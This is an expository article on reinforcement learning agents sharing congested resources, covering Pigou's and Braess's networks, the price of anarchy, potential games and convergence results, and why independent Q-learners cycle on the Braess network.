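# Collaborative and independent reinforcement learning agents in congestion problems

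## Congested resources and agents that learn to use them

In a congestion problem, many agents choose among limited resources, and each resource serves its users worse beyond some load. The agents may be people, such as commuters, or programs that choose on people's behalf. Economists have analysed such problems since the 1920s, usually assuming that every user knows how well each option would serve them and picks the best. Newer studies replace these informed users with reinforcement learning agents, which are programs that try actions, receive a number (the reward) after each one, and come to favour the actions that brought higher rewards. These studies examine how well a population of such agents shares a resource when each learns alone, and what, if anything, improves when they learn together.

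A few hundred cars an hour on a motorway hardly affect one another's speed, but a few thousand slow everyone to a crawl. Data links behave in much the same way. Packets pass straight through a link as long as the computers sharing it send less in total than it can carry. Beyond that point packets wait in a buffer, and once the buffer is full the link drops any more that arrive. In a computing cluster, the resource is a machine that works through its queue at a fixed rate, so a job sent to a busy machine waits for the jobs ahead of it and delays the ones behind.

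Michailidis, Ghebreab and Santos (2026), in *Inequality in Congestion Games with Learning Agents*, formalize this setting as a congestion game. Each resource e has a capacity K, a load x (the number of agents using it) and a cost f(x; K) that never falls as the load rises. Some resources may have a constant cost, such as a road wide enough never to become congested. Each agent picks one option, such as a route made of several road segments, and its cost is the sum of the costs of the resources in that option. The total cost is the sum, over all resources, of the load times the cost at that load.

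Two allocations serve as reference points. In a *user equilibrium*, no agent can do better by changing only its own choice. This is the Nash equilibrium of the congestion problem, and Robert Rosenthal proved in 1973 that every game of this form has one. The *system optimum* is the allocation with the lowest total cost over all agents. The *price of anarchy* is the total cost at the worst equilibrium divided by the total cost at the optimum, so a value of 1 means that every equilibrium has the lowest possible total cost. Both allocations are idealisations. Akman, Psarou and colleagues (2025) point out in *URB*, a benchmark for route-choosing vehicles, that user equilibrium assumes perfect rationality and perfect knowledge of traffic, so real drivers only come near it.

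### Pigou's two roads

The economist Arthur Pigou described the simplest example in 1920. Suppose 1,000 drivers travel from a suburb to a station, each by one of two roads. The wide road always takes 1 minute. The narrow road takes x/1000 minutes when x drivers use it.

For any single driver the narrow road is never the worse choice. Even with all 1,000 drivers on it, it takes 1 minute, the same as the wide one, and with anyone missing it takes less. So self-interest puts everyone on the narrow road, and the total is 1,000 × 1 = 1,000 minutes. (If 999 take the narrow road, the last driver has nothing to gain by joining them, so that is an equilibrium too, with a total of about 999 minutes. The price of anarchy counts the worst.)

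A planner can choose x to minimize the total travel time, which is x · x/1000 minutes on the narrow road plus 1,000 − x minutes on the wide one. The minimum is at x = 500. Half the drivers then spend half a minute each, 250 minutes in all, and the other half spend a minute each, 500 in all. The total is 750 minutes, so the price of anarchy is 1000/750 = 4/3.

The waste comes from delay that drivers cause others but do not experience themselves. One more car on the narrow road adds a thousandth of a minute to the trip of everyone already there. When the road is nearly full, that extra delay, the driver's *marginal cost*, adds up to almost a full minute, while the driver saves almost no time by taking the narrow road. With 500 cars there, a driver's own half minute plus the half minute of delay to others equals the 1 minute on the wide road.

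No driver is worse off at the optimum than at the equilibrium, but the optimum is unstable. Any one of the 500 drivers on the wide road could cut their trip from 1 minute to 0.501 by switching roads. Agents that consider only their own travel time will therefore move away from the optimum even if they start there.

The gap between the equilibrium total and the best possible total depends on how steeply travel time rises with load. Sakos (2025), in *Lecture 15—Price of Anarchy*, shows that 4/3 is the worst possible ratio between the two for any network where travel times are straight-line functions of load and each user is a negligible part of the traffic. With a finite number of users who each add noticeably to the load, the limit rises to 5/2. The ratio can be higher still when travel time rises more steeply. If the narrow road took (x/1000)¹⁰ minutes, it would take almost no time until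 it was nearly full. The equilibrium total would still be 1,000 minutes, but the best total would be about 285, a ratio of about 3.5.

### The Braess network

In Pigou's example half the drivers are no worse off at the equilibrium than at the optimum. The mathematician Dietrich Braess published a network in 1968 in which everybody loses, and it has become a standard test for learning agents. Carissimo, Nagler and Nax (2025), in *Cycles and collusion in congestion games under Q-learning*, use a version with three routes from one origin to one destination. *Up* and *down* each consist of one road with a fixed cost of 1 and one road whose cost equals the fraction of all agents on it. *Cross* joins the two congestible roads by a free link and avoids both fixed-cost roads. With n agents, of whom u take up, d take down and c take cross, the costs are:

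| Route | Cost to each agent on it |
|---|---|
| Up | 1 + (u + c)/n |
| Down | 1 + (d + c)/n |
| Cross | (u + d + 2c)/n |

Before the free link exists, 100 agents split 50 and 50, and each has a cost of 1.5. Once the link opens, the first agent to try it has a cost of 1.01, and others follow. With 25 agents on up, 25 on down and 50 on cross, the crossers have a cost of 1.5, the same as before the link opened, while the rest have a cost of 1.75. When u agents are on up, one that moves to cross lowers its cost by (u − 1)/n, so the movement does not stop until everybody crosses at a cost of 2. Up and down then also cost 2, so nobody gains by leaving. The new link has made every trip a third longer. The best allocation is still half up and half down at a cost of 1.5 each, so the price of anarchy is again 4/3.

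In some networks, the equilibrium is already optimal. Michailidis and colleagues computed equilibria for two networks with 100 agents at each of two starting points. In a Braess network adapted to two origins, the extra link raised the total cost at equilibrium from 300 to 400, while the optimum stayed at 300. In a simplified Amsterdam metro, the equilibrium matched the optimum in all three stages they modelled, with a total cost of 9,700 before the North–South line, 7,349 with it, and 6,648 after a further link. If self-interested agents find an equilibrium that is already optimal, cooperation cannot lower the total cost, and a study of collaborative learning on that network can at most show faster or steadier learning.

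### Learning by trial and error

The calculations so far assume agents that know the cost table. A reinforcement learning agent has only its own trips to go on. In *Q-learning*, the simplest widely used method, the agent stores one number per action, Q(a), its running estimate of the reward that action a brings. In route choice the reward is usually the travel time with a minus sign, so that a shorter trip means a higher reward. After taking action a and receiving reward r, the agent updates its estimate:

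Q(a) ← Q(a) + α (r − Q(a))

The *learning rate* α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far each new trip moves the estimate. If an agent values cross at −1.5 and then takes it with a travel time of 2, a learning rate of 0.1 moves the estimate to −1.55. With α = 1 the estimate would reflect only the latest trip, and with α = 0 it would never change. For tasks with several steps, the rule also includes the discounted value of the best action in the next situation. An agent that picks one route a day doesn't need this term.

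The agent must also try routes that currently look bad, or it will never find out if they have improved. Agents commonly do this by picking a random action with probability ε, the *exploration rate*, and otherwise picking the action with the highest estimate.

Policy gradient methods directly learn a probability for each action, raising it when the action's result is better than expected and lowering it when the result is worse. Many of them train a second component, the critic, to estimate what result to expect.

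### Independent learners and the moving target

Q-learning is guaranteed to learn the right values for a single agent in a fixed, fully visible environment, if the agent explores enough and lowers its learning rate suitably. The easiest way to handle many agents is to give each its own copy of the method. Such an *independent learner* learns only from its own experience and treats all other agents as part of its surroundings.

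In a congestion problem, an agent's environment consists mostly of other learners, so the value of an action changes as they change their behaviour. This is called *non-stationarity*. In *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) states that an independent learner faces an ordinary single-agent problem as long as the other agents keep their behaviour fixed, but not when they are learning too. The usual justification for independent learning therefore applies to one newcomer among drivers whose behaviour is settled, but not to a training run in which everyone starts together.

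In the Braess network, suppose an agent last tried the up route when traffic was evenly split, and estimated its travel time at 1.5. The other agents have since moved to the cross route, and the up route now takes 2. The agent's estimate is still 1.5 because basic Q-learning updates only the action just taken. With three routes and an exploration rate of 0.01, a typical setting in these studies, an agent tries any particular out-of-favour route about once in 300 trips. With a learning rate of 0.1, it needs about ten tries, or 3,000 trips, to correct two thirds of the error, and by then the traffic may have moved again.

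No choice of learning rate removes the problem. Carissimo and colleagues explain that a low rate averages out the noise that other agents' random exploration adds to travel times but responds slowly to real shifts, while a high rate responds quickly to both. The convergence guarantee does not carry over either. According to Amato's *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), it is an open question under which conditions independent Q-learners converge, and to what. Policy gradient learners, however, do reach a local optimum under mild assumptions if they all receive the same reward and update simultaneously on data they generated together. At a local optimum, no small change in behaviour improves the result.

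### What "collaborative" can mean

Researchers use "collaborative" and "cooperative" to describe at least three different properties, and a set of agents can have any one of them without the others.

Whether agents have **a common objective** depends on their reward. An agent with an *own reward* learns only from its own outcome, such as its travel time. Under a *shared reward*, every agent in the group receives the same number, which measures the performance of the whole group. Schemes such as the difference reward fall between the two. An agent's difference reward is the performance of the whole system minus what it would have been without that agent. Any reward that depends on the group raises the problem of *credit assignment*, which is working out how much one agent's action contributed to the joint result.

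In **joint training**, a central learner sees the observations and actions of all agents during training, usually in a simulator, but each agent later acts only on its own observations. This is called centralised training with decentralised execution. Amato says that nobody has formally defined the phrase, and applies it to any method that learns using information or coordination that the agents will lack later.

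Agents can collaborate when they make decisions, through **shared information or coordinated choice**. They may pass on what they have observed or learned, which Ming Tan compared with independent learning in 1993. Under full central control, one controller chooses for everyone. This is the most powerful arrangement but the hardest to scale, because the number of joint choices grows exponentially with the number of agents. For example, 100 agents with three routes each have 3¹⁰⁰ joint choices, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷.

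Pigou's roads show why the distinction matters. If all 1,000 drivers have perfect information about both roads but their rewards are unchanged, the narrow road is still never the worse choice, so the equilibrium total stays at 1,000 minutes. Training the drivers jointly on their own travel times may help them find that equilibrium but does not change it. If each driver is instead rewarded for reducing total travel time, the even split becomes stable, because any driver who switches roads raises the total from 750 to 750.001 minutes. A controller that assigns the roads could also keep the total at 750 if it were designed to minimise it. The reward determines where learning should end up, while the other two kinds of collaboration mainly affect whether and how fast the agents get there.

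In practice, agents can share a reward without sharing information, or share information while pursuing separate rewards. The independent Q-learners in Amato's textbook treatment all receive a shared reward, but none of them sees what the others do or learn. MADDPG, a joint training method from 2017, gives each agent its own critic that takes every agent's actions as input, so agents with conflicting rewards can train together. Commuters who follow the same live traffic map also share information while each pursues a private goal.

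### Four algorithms, and comparisons that change two things at once

Four algorithms recur in the experiments on congestion. Two train agents independently and two train them jointly. Two of the four build on proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy gradient method that keeps each update small. The last column of the table gives the reward that Akman and colleagues paired with each algorithm in their main test. In that test, 40% of the drivers in three simulated towns become autonomous vehicles (AVs) that learn their routes.

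| Algorithm | Training | How it works | Reward in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| IQL (independent Q-learning) | Independent | Each agent runs Q-learning on its own experience, usually with a neural network in place of the table | Own |
| IPPO (independent PPO) | Independent | Each agent adjusts its choice probabilities by PPO, with a critic that sees only what the agent sees | Own |
| MAPPO (multi-agent PPO) | Joint | Works like IPPO, but the critic sees information from all agents during training | Shared |
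| QMIX | Joint | Each agent has its own action values, and a mixing network combines them into one value for the group, which training fits to the shared reward | Shared |

The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that the critic in MAPPO can safely have access to all information because the agents do not use it when they act. QMIX lets its agents act separately by restricting the mixing network so that raising one agent's value can never lower the group's. Each agent that picks its own best action then also picks its part of the best joint action, as estimated by the network. Amato notes that this method should fail where the right action for one agent depends on what others do at the same moment, as it does in congestion. Whether one more driver on Pigou's narrow road helps the group depends on whether 400 or 600 others have chosen it. Akman and colleagues reduce this problem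 by letting the vehicles choose in order of departure, each knowing which routes earlier vehicles took.

All four algorithms get that same view in their test, but their rewards and training differ. The two independent algorithms learn from each agent's own travel time, and the two jointly trained ones learn from the group's. If QMIX beats IQL, the cause could therefore be the shared reward, the joint training or both. Many studies have this design, partly because QMIX requires a shared reward. The effect of joint training can be isolated by giving the independent algorithms the group's reward too. IPPO and MAPPO, for example, would then differ only in what the critic sees.

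There are good reasons for that control. Amato reports that, under mild assumptions, critics with access to all agents' information are in theory no better than separate ones. Amato also reports that the two often perform alike in experiments, and that the central critic sometimes does worse because it has too much information to process. The label "independent" also needs checking, because standard implementations of IPPO, including those behind its best-known results, train a single network on all agents' data, which is already a form of joint training.

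## What independent learners settle on

In many congestion problems, independent learners settle down rather than reacting to each other's changes forever. They settle because any agent that improves its own outcome also lowers a quantity common to the whole group, though this quantity is not the total cost.

### Rosenthal's potential

Rosenthal's proof that every congestion game has an equilibrium rests on a function known as the *potential*. For each resource, add up its cost at loads 1, 2, 3 and so on up to its present load, then sum over all resources:

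Φ = Σₑ [fₑ(1) + fₑ(2) + … + fₑ(xₑ)]

Suppose an agent leaves resource a, with load x, for resource b, with load y. Its cost changes from f_a(x) to f_b(y + 1). The potential loses f_a(x), the last term of a's sum, and gains f_b(y + 1) as a new term in b's sum, so it changes by exactly the same amount as the agent's cost. The same holds for routes with several segments, since any segment that the old and new routes share keeps its load.

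Every switch that benefits the agent making it therefore lowers the potential. There are only finitely many allocations, so a series of such switches, made one at a time, must end, and it can end only at a user equilibrium, where nobody gains by switching. Simultaneous switches may not lower the potential. If all drivers are on one of two identical roads and all switch at once, the potential stays the same and everybody is as badly off as before. Learning algorithms avoid such mass switches by changing behaviour in small steps.

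If x of the 1000 drivers on Pigou's two roads take the narrow one, the potential is (1000 − x) + x(x + 1)/2000, or about (1000 − x) + x²/2000. The total cost is (1000 − x) + x²/1000.

| Drivers on the narrow road | Potential | Total cost (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 250 | 781 | 813 |
| 500 | 625 | 750 |
| 750 | 532 | 813 |
| 1,000 | 500.5 | 1,000 |

The potential keeps falling until x = 1,000, while the total cost starts rising at x = 500. The potential adds up the delay each driver would meet if they joined the road one at a time, but leaves out the delay each one adds for the drivers already there. In the Braess network with 100 agents, the potential falls from 125.5 to 101 as all the agents move to the cross route, while the total cost rises from 150 to 200.

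Independent learners with their own rewards minimise the potential rather than the total cost, and more training or a better algorithm only brings them closer to the potential's minimum. This does no harm if, for example, the cost of every resource is proportional to its load, with no fixed part, and there are many agents. The potential is then half the total cost at every allocation, so both are lowest at the same point. Pigou's roads lose time because one has a fixed cost and the other does not.

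### Bounds on the loss

The 4/3 limit for straight-line costs and users who are each a negligible part of the load has a short proof. Let a resource with cost f(x) = ax + b, where a and b are not negative, carry load x at the equilibrium and load y at the optimum. Then

y · f(x) ≤ y · f(y) + ¼ · x · f(x),

because the difference between y · f(x) and y · f(y) is a · y(x − y), and y(x − y) is never more than x²/4. Summed over resources, the left side is what the users would pay if each took its optimal route while the loads stayed as they are at the equilibrium. At an equilibrium no user gains by such a move, so the equilibrium total is at most the left side. It follows that the equilibrium total is at most the optimal total plus a quarter of itself, which gives the ratio 4/3.

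With finitely many users, an agent that switches to a resource raises the load there by one, so the left side becomes y · f(x + 1). The best inequality of this form has coefficients of 5/3 on the optimal cost and 1/3 on the equilibrium cost, so the upper bound on the ratio of equilibrium cost to optimal cost becomes (5/3)/(1 − 1/3) = 5/2.

When costs are linear in load, the total cost at a pure equilibrium can be at most 5/2 times the lowest possible total, and three agents are enough to reach that ratio. Suppose there are six resources, g1 to g3 and h1 to h3, each with a cost equal to its load. Agent 1 can use either g1 and h1, or g2, h2 and h3. Agent 2 can use either g2 and h2, or g3, h3 and h1. Agent 3 can use either g3 and h3, or g1, h1 and h2. If all three choose their short option, each has a cost of 2 and the total is 6, the lowest possible. If all three choose their long option, each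 has a cost of 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 and the total is 15. An agent that then switches back alone uses one resource with load 2 and another with load 3, so its cost is still 5. The long options are therefore an equilibrium.

### Regret

These bounds apply to equilibria, which learners may never reach. *Regret* measures learning whether or not they reach one. An agent's regret over a period is its average cost minus the average cost it would have had by taking the best single action every time, with everyone else behaving as they did. A driver who takes Pigou's wide road for 100 days while 500 others use the narrow one spends 1 minute a day on it. The narrow road would have taken 0.501 minutes, so the driver's regret is 0.499 minutes.

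Simple algorithms can push this number towards zero whatever the other agents do. One such algorithm keeps a weight for each action, cuts each weight in proportion to that action's cost, and picks actions with probabilities proportional to their weights. Other versions need only the cost of the action taken.

Roughgarden (2015) showed in *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy* that bounds on the price of anarchy in many games extend to agents of this sort. If an agent has no regret, its average cost is at most what it would have been had the agent always taken its optimal route. Summing this over agents and applying the inequality above to each day's loads gives the same bound of 4/3 or 5/2, now for the average total cost over the whole period. Traffic may keep changing from day to day, and the total cost on a single day may exceed the bound.

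A bound of this kind limits how high the total can be, but vanishing regret doesn't bring the total down to the optimum. On Pigou's roads it pushes the total up to about 1,000 minutes. Every trip on the wide road while the narrow one has room adds to the driver's regret, so agents whose regret vanishes must crowd onto the narrow road. The guarantee also doesn't cover the Q-learners described earlier, which explore at a constant rate and can fall into cycles.

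### Policy gradients when the state changes

The games so far start afresh each day, but on real roads and links, the queue from one minute carries over into the next. A *Markov game* adds a state, such as the queue lengths, that changes from step to step and may depend on the agents' actions. Each agent has a policy, which gives the probability of each action in each state. The policy's value is the sum of the agent's rewards over time, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ per step.

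*Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games* (Leonardos, Overman and colleagues, 2021) extended the potential to this setting. In a *Markov potential game*, when a single agent changes its policy, its value changes by the same amount as the potential, which is one function of all the agents' policies. The gradient of an agent's value with respect to its own policy is therefore also the gradient of the potential. If all agents follow their own gradients at the same time, the group moves exactly as a single learner would if it were climbing the potential, since agents here maximize rewards instead of minimizing costs. Leonardos and colleagues proved that any point where this climb stops is a Nash equilibrium, and that small enough steps bring the agents close to one.

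A game can be an ordinary potential game in every state without being a Markov potential game. Leonardos and colleagues construct an example with two agents and two states. Agent A earns 2 per step in one state and agent B earns 2 per step in the other, whatever they do. The state changes when their choices differ and stays the same when they match. In the state where A earns, A wants to match and B wants to differ, so for any fixed pair of choices, one of them would do better by switching. The game therefore has no equilibrium without randomisation, which every Markov potential game has. Such cases cannot arise if the agents' actions do not affect the state. This condition holds when the state is the weather or the time of day, but not when it is a queue that the agents lengthen.

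Later work improved the rates. Ding, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Independent Policy Gradient for Large-Scale Markov Potential Games*, dropped from the update a factor that slows learning in rarely visited states. Their bound does not explicitly depend on the number of states, and it grows polynomially rather than exponentially with the number of agents. *Independent Natural Policy Gradient Always Converges in Markov Potential Games* (2021) had shown that another update, which multiplies each action's probability by an exponential of its advantage over the current policy, eventually converges at a fixed small step size. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Fast Convergence of Independent Natural Policy Gradient for Markov Potential Games*, proved a convergence rate for this update. In the table, ε is the most any agent could still gain by changing only its own policy.

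| Result | What the agents need | Effort to reach ε | Extra effort for a tenfold smaller ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leonardos and colleagues | Exact gradients | 1/ε² updates | 100 times |
| Leonardos and colleagues | Sampled play | 1/ε⁶ updates | 1,000,000 times |
| Ding and colleagues | Exact gradients | 1/ε² updates | 100 times |
| Ding and colleagues | Sampled play, action values linear in known features | 1/ε⁵ samples | 100,000 times |
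| Sun and colleagues | Exact evaluation, isolated equilibria, a lasting gap between best and second-best actions | 1/ε updates | 10 times |

The rates guarantee that the average over the run, or some policy along the way, is close to equilibrium, but not that the last policy is. The rates also hide large constants. For eight agents, four actions, two states and γ = 0.99, the formula of Leonardos and colleagues for exact gradients gives about 10¹⁵ updates to reach ε = 0.1, even with its remaining constants set to 1. It also calls for a step size of about 10⁻⁸, whereas their experiment converged with 10⁻⁴, though not reliably with 10⁻³. The theorems are therefore better evidence of where the learners are heading than of how long they take.

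The fastest rate requires a positive gap between the best and second-best actions, and isolated equilibria. Simple congestion problems violate both conditions. When all of Pigou's drivers are on the narrow road, both roads take 1 minute, so the gap is zero. Any one driver can then mix the two roads in any proportion without leaving equilibrium, so the equilibria are not isolated. The Braess network has the same tie. Congestion tends to produce ties because drivers keep moving to the faster road until it is no longer faster. Sun and colleagues observed a gap that stayed above zero, but in a game with three agents and random rewards.

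These theorems also don't determine which equilibrium the agents reach. A Markov potential game can have several equilibria that give the agents different values, and learning may stop at any of them. Leonardos and colleagues left open how the price of anarchy carries over to such games.

### A test game that rewards crowding

The "congestion game" experiments in this literature are less informative about roads and links than the name suggests. Leonardos and colleagues tested their method on eight agents choosing among four facilities. An agent's reward is the facility's weight times the number of agents there, so a facility becomes more rewarding as more agents choose it. If more than four agents choose the same facility, the game moves from a "safe" state to a "distancing" state, where everyone's reward drops by a large constant. It returns to the safe state once no facility holds more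 than two agents. The agents learned to split evenly between the two best facilities in the safe state and to spread out two per facility in the distancing state.

Ding and colleagues and Sun and colleagues reused this game. Each extra agent in the game helps the others up to the threshold, so the result cannot show how much independent learners lose on a road, where each extra driver slows the others from early on. The plots show the distance between the current policies and the equilibrium policies the run converged to, so they measure how quickly learning stopped but not how good the outcome was.

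### Learners who see only their own costs

An agent on a real network knows only its own actions and their costs, not exact gradients. *High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games* (Etesami, 2026) gives the newest guarantees for this case, and for games that only approximately have a potential. In an α-potential game, when one agent changes its policy, the change in its value matches the change in the potential to within α. This allows for queues that agents lengthen themselves, if each agent's influence is small.

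Etesami measures progress by *Nash regret*, which Ding and colleagues defined as the most that any one agent could gain in a round by changing its policy while the others keep theirs, averaged over all rounds. Ordinary regret compares an agent with one fixed action for the whole period, whereas Nash regret allows a new best reply every round, so a small value means the group was close to equilibrium most of the time.

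If agents hold their policies fixed while they collect data, the Nash regret after T rounds shrinks roughly as T^(−1/4). If they update after every single cost, without pauses or resets, it shrinks as T^(−2/15). Halving the regret therefore takes 16 times as many rounds in the first case and about 180 times as many in the second. Some error remains however long the agents train, and its size depends on α and on how strongly one agent's action affects the next state.

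Etesami applies this to congestion games in which each resource has its own state, which changes with its load. In the scheduling example, the agents are job owners, the resources are machines with changing conditions, and each owner sees delays only for its own jobs. The remaining error approaches zero as one agent's effect on a machine's state shrinks to zero. According to Etesami, an earlier algorithm for these games, by Cui and colleagues, used a central computer to solve for an equilibrium at every update. Etesami's algorithm needs no coordinator, but every agent must observe the state of the whole system, and every state must occur regularly.

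Learning is much harder when agents cannot see the state, because an agent's best policy may depend on everything it has observed. In *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games*, Jordan and Kamgarpour (2026) let each agent act on a window of its most recent observations and actions. They proved that these agents reach an approximate equilibrium without communicating. The resources required grow somewhat faster than any polynomial as the accuracy rises, but not exponentially with the number of agents. In simulations that included transmitters sharing a channel, longer windows gave a closer approximation.

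The proof relies on two assumptions. Old observations must lose their relevance at an exponential rate, and each agent's hidden state must depend only on its own actions, so that agents affect one another only through their rewards. A transmitter's own backlog could satisfy the second assumption, but a queue of cars at a junction cannot, because every agent's choices affect it.

Almost none of these results cover neural networks. If each agent has its own network, the gradient of its value with respect to the network's parameters is still the gradient of the potential, so small steps along the exact gradient still increase the potential. But learning can now stop at a point where no small change in the parameters helps even though a different policy would, and such a point need not be an equilibrium. Ding and colleagues expected their analysis to extend to some very wide networks and left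 that to future work. When independent PPO with neural networks settles near an equilibrium in a traffic simulator, the theory makes this plausible but doesn't guarantee it.

Agents that occasionally exchange data can learn from less of it. In Xiong and Singh (2026), *Cooperative Multi-agent RL with Communication constraints*, agents can access shared reward data only during communication rounds. Between rounds they must reweight old data to fit their new policies, which becomes less reliable as the policies change. Xiong and Singh have the agents predict their next several policies and collect data for all of them in one round. In potential games, the agents still settle on a Nash equilibrium, and getting within ε of one takes on the order of ε^(−3/4) rounds and ε^(−11/4) samples. For ε = 0.01, that is about 30 rounds and 300,000 samples, ignoring constants.

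### Reaching the optimum without talking

Seeing only one's own payoffs does not by itself rule out the system optimum. Boyarski, Leshem and Krishnamurthy (2021), in *Distributed learning in congested environments with partial information*, study many agents sharing a few resources, such as servers. Users of a resource take equal turns, so an agent's payoff is its private value for that resource divided by the load. Agents observe their payoffs with noise and cannot communicate. The algorithm repeats three phases:

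1. **Estimation.** All agents visit each resource together, which shows each agent its payoff at full load. Then each agent visits the first resource with probability ½. Comparing the average payoff with the earlier one gives an estimate of the number of agents, and from that the payoff at any load.
2. **Negotiation.** Each agent is either content or discontent. Discontent agents pick resources at random, and content ones almost always stay put. An agent is more likely to become content when its payoff is high, so the group spends most of its time in the allocation with the highest total payoff.
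3. **Exploitation.** Each agent keeps the resource it used most often late in the negotiation. This phase doubles in length every time.

Boyarski and colleagues proved that the group's accumulated shortfall from the optimal total grows only slightly faster than the cube of the logarithm of time. The agents reach the optimum because they all follow the same protocol, even when it requires them to stay with a resource that may not be the best one for them individually. An agent trying to maximize its own payoff could do better by deviating from the protocol.

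The method is also practical only for small groups. The estimate of the number of agents N depends on a difference of size 2⁻ᴺ between average payoffs, which is about one in a million for 20 agents. At the parameter values that Boyarski and colleagues recommend, a content agent explores with a probability of at most 0.1ᴺ. With 20 agents, that is at most once in 10²⁰ blocks of the negotiation, so the logarithmic bound would apply only after an impractically long time.

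## When independent learners cycle instead of settling

The convergence theorems cover agents that change their behaviour in small steps, but most Q-learners change theirs abruptly. Apart from random exploration, they always take the route they estimate to be best, so a tiny change in one estimate can move an agent to another route. On the Braess network, such agents can drift in and out of equilibrium indefinitely, and on average they travel faster than they would at equilibrium.

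In *Counter-intuitive Effects of Q-learning Exploration in a Congestion Dilemma* (2024), Cesare Carissimo reported that 100 Q-learners that never stopped exploring went through cycles, and that an exploration rate of 1% gave the best results. Carissimo and colleagues extended this work in 2025 by varying how fast the agents learn and what they see, again with 100 Q-learners exploring at 1%. They ran each setting for 100,000 rounds and repeated it 40 times. The agents remembered earlier rounds only through their estimates and could not observe one another.

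The average travel time fell abruptly towards the optimum of 1.5, crept back up towards the equilibrium value of 2, and then fell again. Some groups started at the equilibrium, with estimates that sent everyone to the cross route in the first round. Their average travel times still varied with the learning rate in much the same way as those of groups with random starting estimates.

### Stale estimates

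The cycles are easier to follow once the cost table is simplified. Since u + d + c = n, the travel times are:

- up: 2 − d/n
- down: 2 − u/n
- cross: 2 − (u + d)/n

Cross is therefore never slower than the other two routes, and an agent on up could usually save time by switching to cross. The group beats the equilibrium only while many agents miss this saving because their estimates for the routes they are not taking are out of date.

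Suppose the agents are split evenly between up and down, and each last took cross when it was crowded. Their trips take 1.5, and they still estimate about 2 for cross, although the first agent to switch would need only 1.01. They can discover this only through random exploration, and in a group of 100 somebody tries cross about every three rounds. With a learning rate of 0.7, a single trip lowers that agent's estimate from 2 to about 1.31, which is below 1.5, so the agent keeps crossing. Others find the route in the same way. Each agent that moves from up to cross slows those on down, and each that moves from down to cross slows those on up, so the group's average travel time gradually rises.

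Near the equilibrium all three routes take about 2, so very small differences decide where agents go. Agents that cross in the same round have the same travel time, so with a learning rate of 0.7, the gap between any two of their estimates for cross shrinks to 30% of its previous size. These estimates therefore rise almost together, and in a single round they can climb above many agents' old estimates for up or down. A single agent that leaves cross gains nothing, because up still takes 2. If 80 agents leave together, 40 for up and 40 for down, those routes take only 1.6. The 80 agents then stay there because their estimates for cross are still close to 2, although cross now takes 1.2. The slow return to the equilibrium then starts again.

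Carissimo and colleagues attribute the cycles to such delays, which nobody programmed into the agents. They saw no straightforward way to express the system in equations, so they based their explanation on experiments in which they changed the delays and observed the effect on the cycles.

### How the learning rate shapes the cycles

Two measures describe the cycles. The *period* is the average number of rounds in a full cycle. The *asymmetry* is the share of rounds in which the average travel time did not fall. Asymmetry is about one half for an even wave and close to 1 for a long climb followed by a sudden drop.

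Carissimo and colleagues saw long cycles with long flat stretches near the equilibrium at a learning rate of 0.01, and short, steep cycles at 0.7. The cycles were shortest and most asymmetric at a rate of about 0.6, and the average travel time was lowest between 0.6 and 0.8. The researchers caution that these values depend on the other settings, and they claim only that faster learning tends to help the group.

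A rough calculation shows how strongly the learning rate affects the time an agent takes to switch routes. An agent whose trips take 1.5 might estimate that cross takes 2 when it would now take 1.01. With a learning rate of 0.7, one trip on cross brings the estimate below 1.5, and at 1% exploration that trip happens after about 300 rounds. With a rate of 0.01, the agent needs about 70 trips, or 21,000 rounds, which is a fifth of the experiment. These figures give only the order of magnitude, because cross slows down as other agents start using it.

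### Feedback on routes not taken

If stale estimates cause the cycles, keeping the estimates up to date should stop them. To test this, Carissimo and colleagues let agents also learn from travel times on the routes they had not taken, at a separate learning rate β. Agents learn only from their own trips when β = 0, and update all three estimates at the same rate every round when β equals the main learning rate.

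Updating all the estimates together removed the cycles, and higher values of β made the group slower. Both effects follow from the cost table. Cross is at least as fast as the other routes in every round, so any average of past travel times is also at least as low for cross, provided all the estimates cover the same rounds. Once their starting estimates have faded, fully informed agents have no reason to take up or down, and they end up at the equilibrium.

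An individual agent always did better by using the extra feedback, even though the group did worse when everybody used it. Carissimo and colleagues therefore suggest that a traffic authority might limit how quickly drivers can learn about other routes. This advice applies to networks like this one, where stale estimates happen to keep drivers off an overused link. Stale estimates have no such benefit where the equilibrium is already optimal.

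### Replications and other learning rules

In *Understanding Fairness in Congestion Games with Learning Agents*, Michailidis, Ghebreab and Santos (2025) ran a similar experiment on a Braess network with two origins. They used 200 Q-learners with a learning rate of 0.01 and constant exploration, and averaged the last 2,000 of 10,000 rounds. They report that the agents moved between the optimum and the equilibrium, and came closer to the optimum as exploration increased.

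At the exploration rates for which they give figures, random choice accounts for nearly all of the gain. If every agent crossed except when exploring, a share k = ε/3 of the agents would be on up and the same share on down, and the average travel time would be 2 − 2k(1 − k). Dividing by the optimum of 1.5 gives almost exactly the ratios they measured:

| Exploration rate | Measured travel time ÷ optimum | Ratio if agents always crossed except when exploring |
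|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.251 | 1.250 |
| 0.4 | 1.180 | 1.179 |
| 0.6 | 1.122 | 1.120 |
| 0.8 | 1.075 | 1.073 |
| 1.0 | 1.039 | 1.037 |

At these rates, agents come closer to the optimum because they choose at random more often, which spreads them over the network without coordination. With 1% exploration, the same formula gives an average of 1.993, so random choice cannot explain the deep drops in Carissimo's experiments. Michailidis and colleagues also found that the cost peaks at an exploration rate of 0.1 or below and falls beyond that. This is consistent with stale estimates lowering the cost when exploration is rare and random scattering lowering it when exploration is frequent.

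In their 2026 study, Michailidis and colleagues let exploration fade over time. On the two-origin Braess network, agents with equal learning rates ended between the optimum and the equilibrium. In the Amsterdam metro model, where the optimum and equilibrium coincide, the agents eventually reached the equilibrium, but only after a long period of higher costs. Agents that stop exploring can keep a mistaken estimate permanently, so a group can stop short of the equilibrium without cycling.

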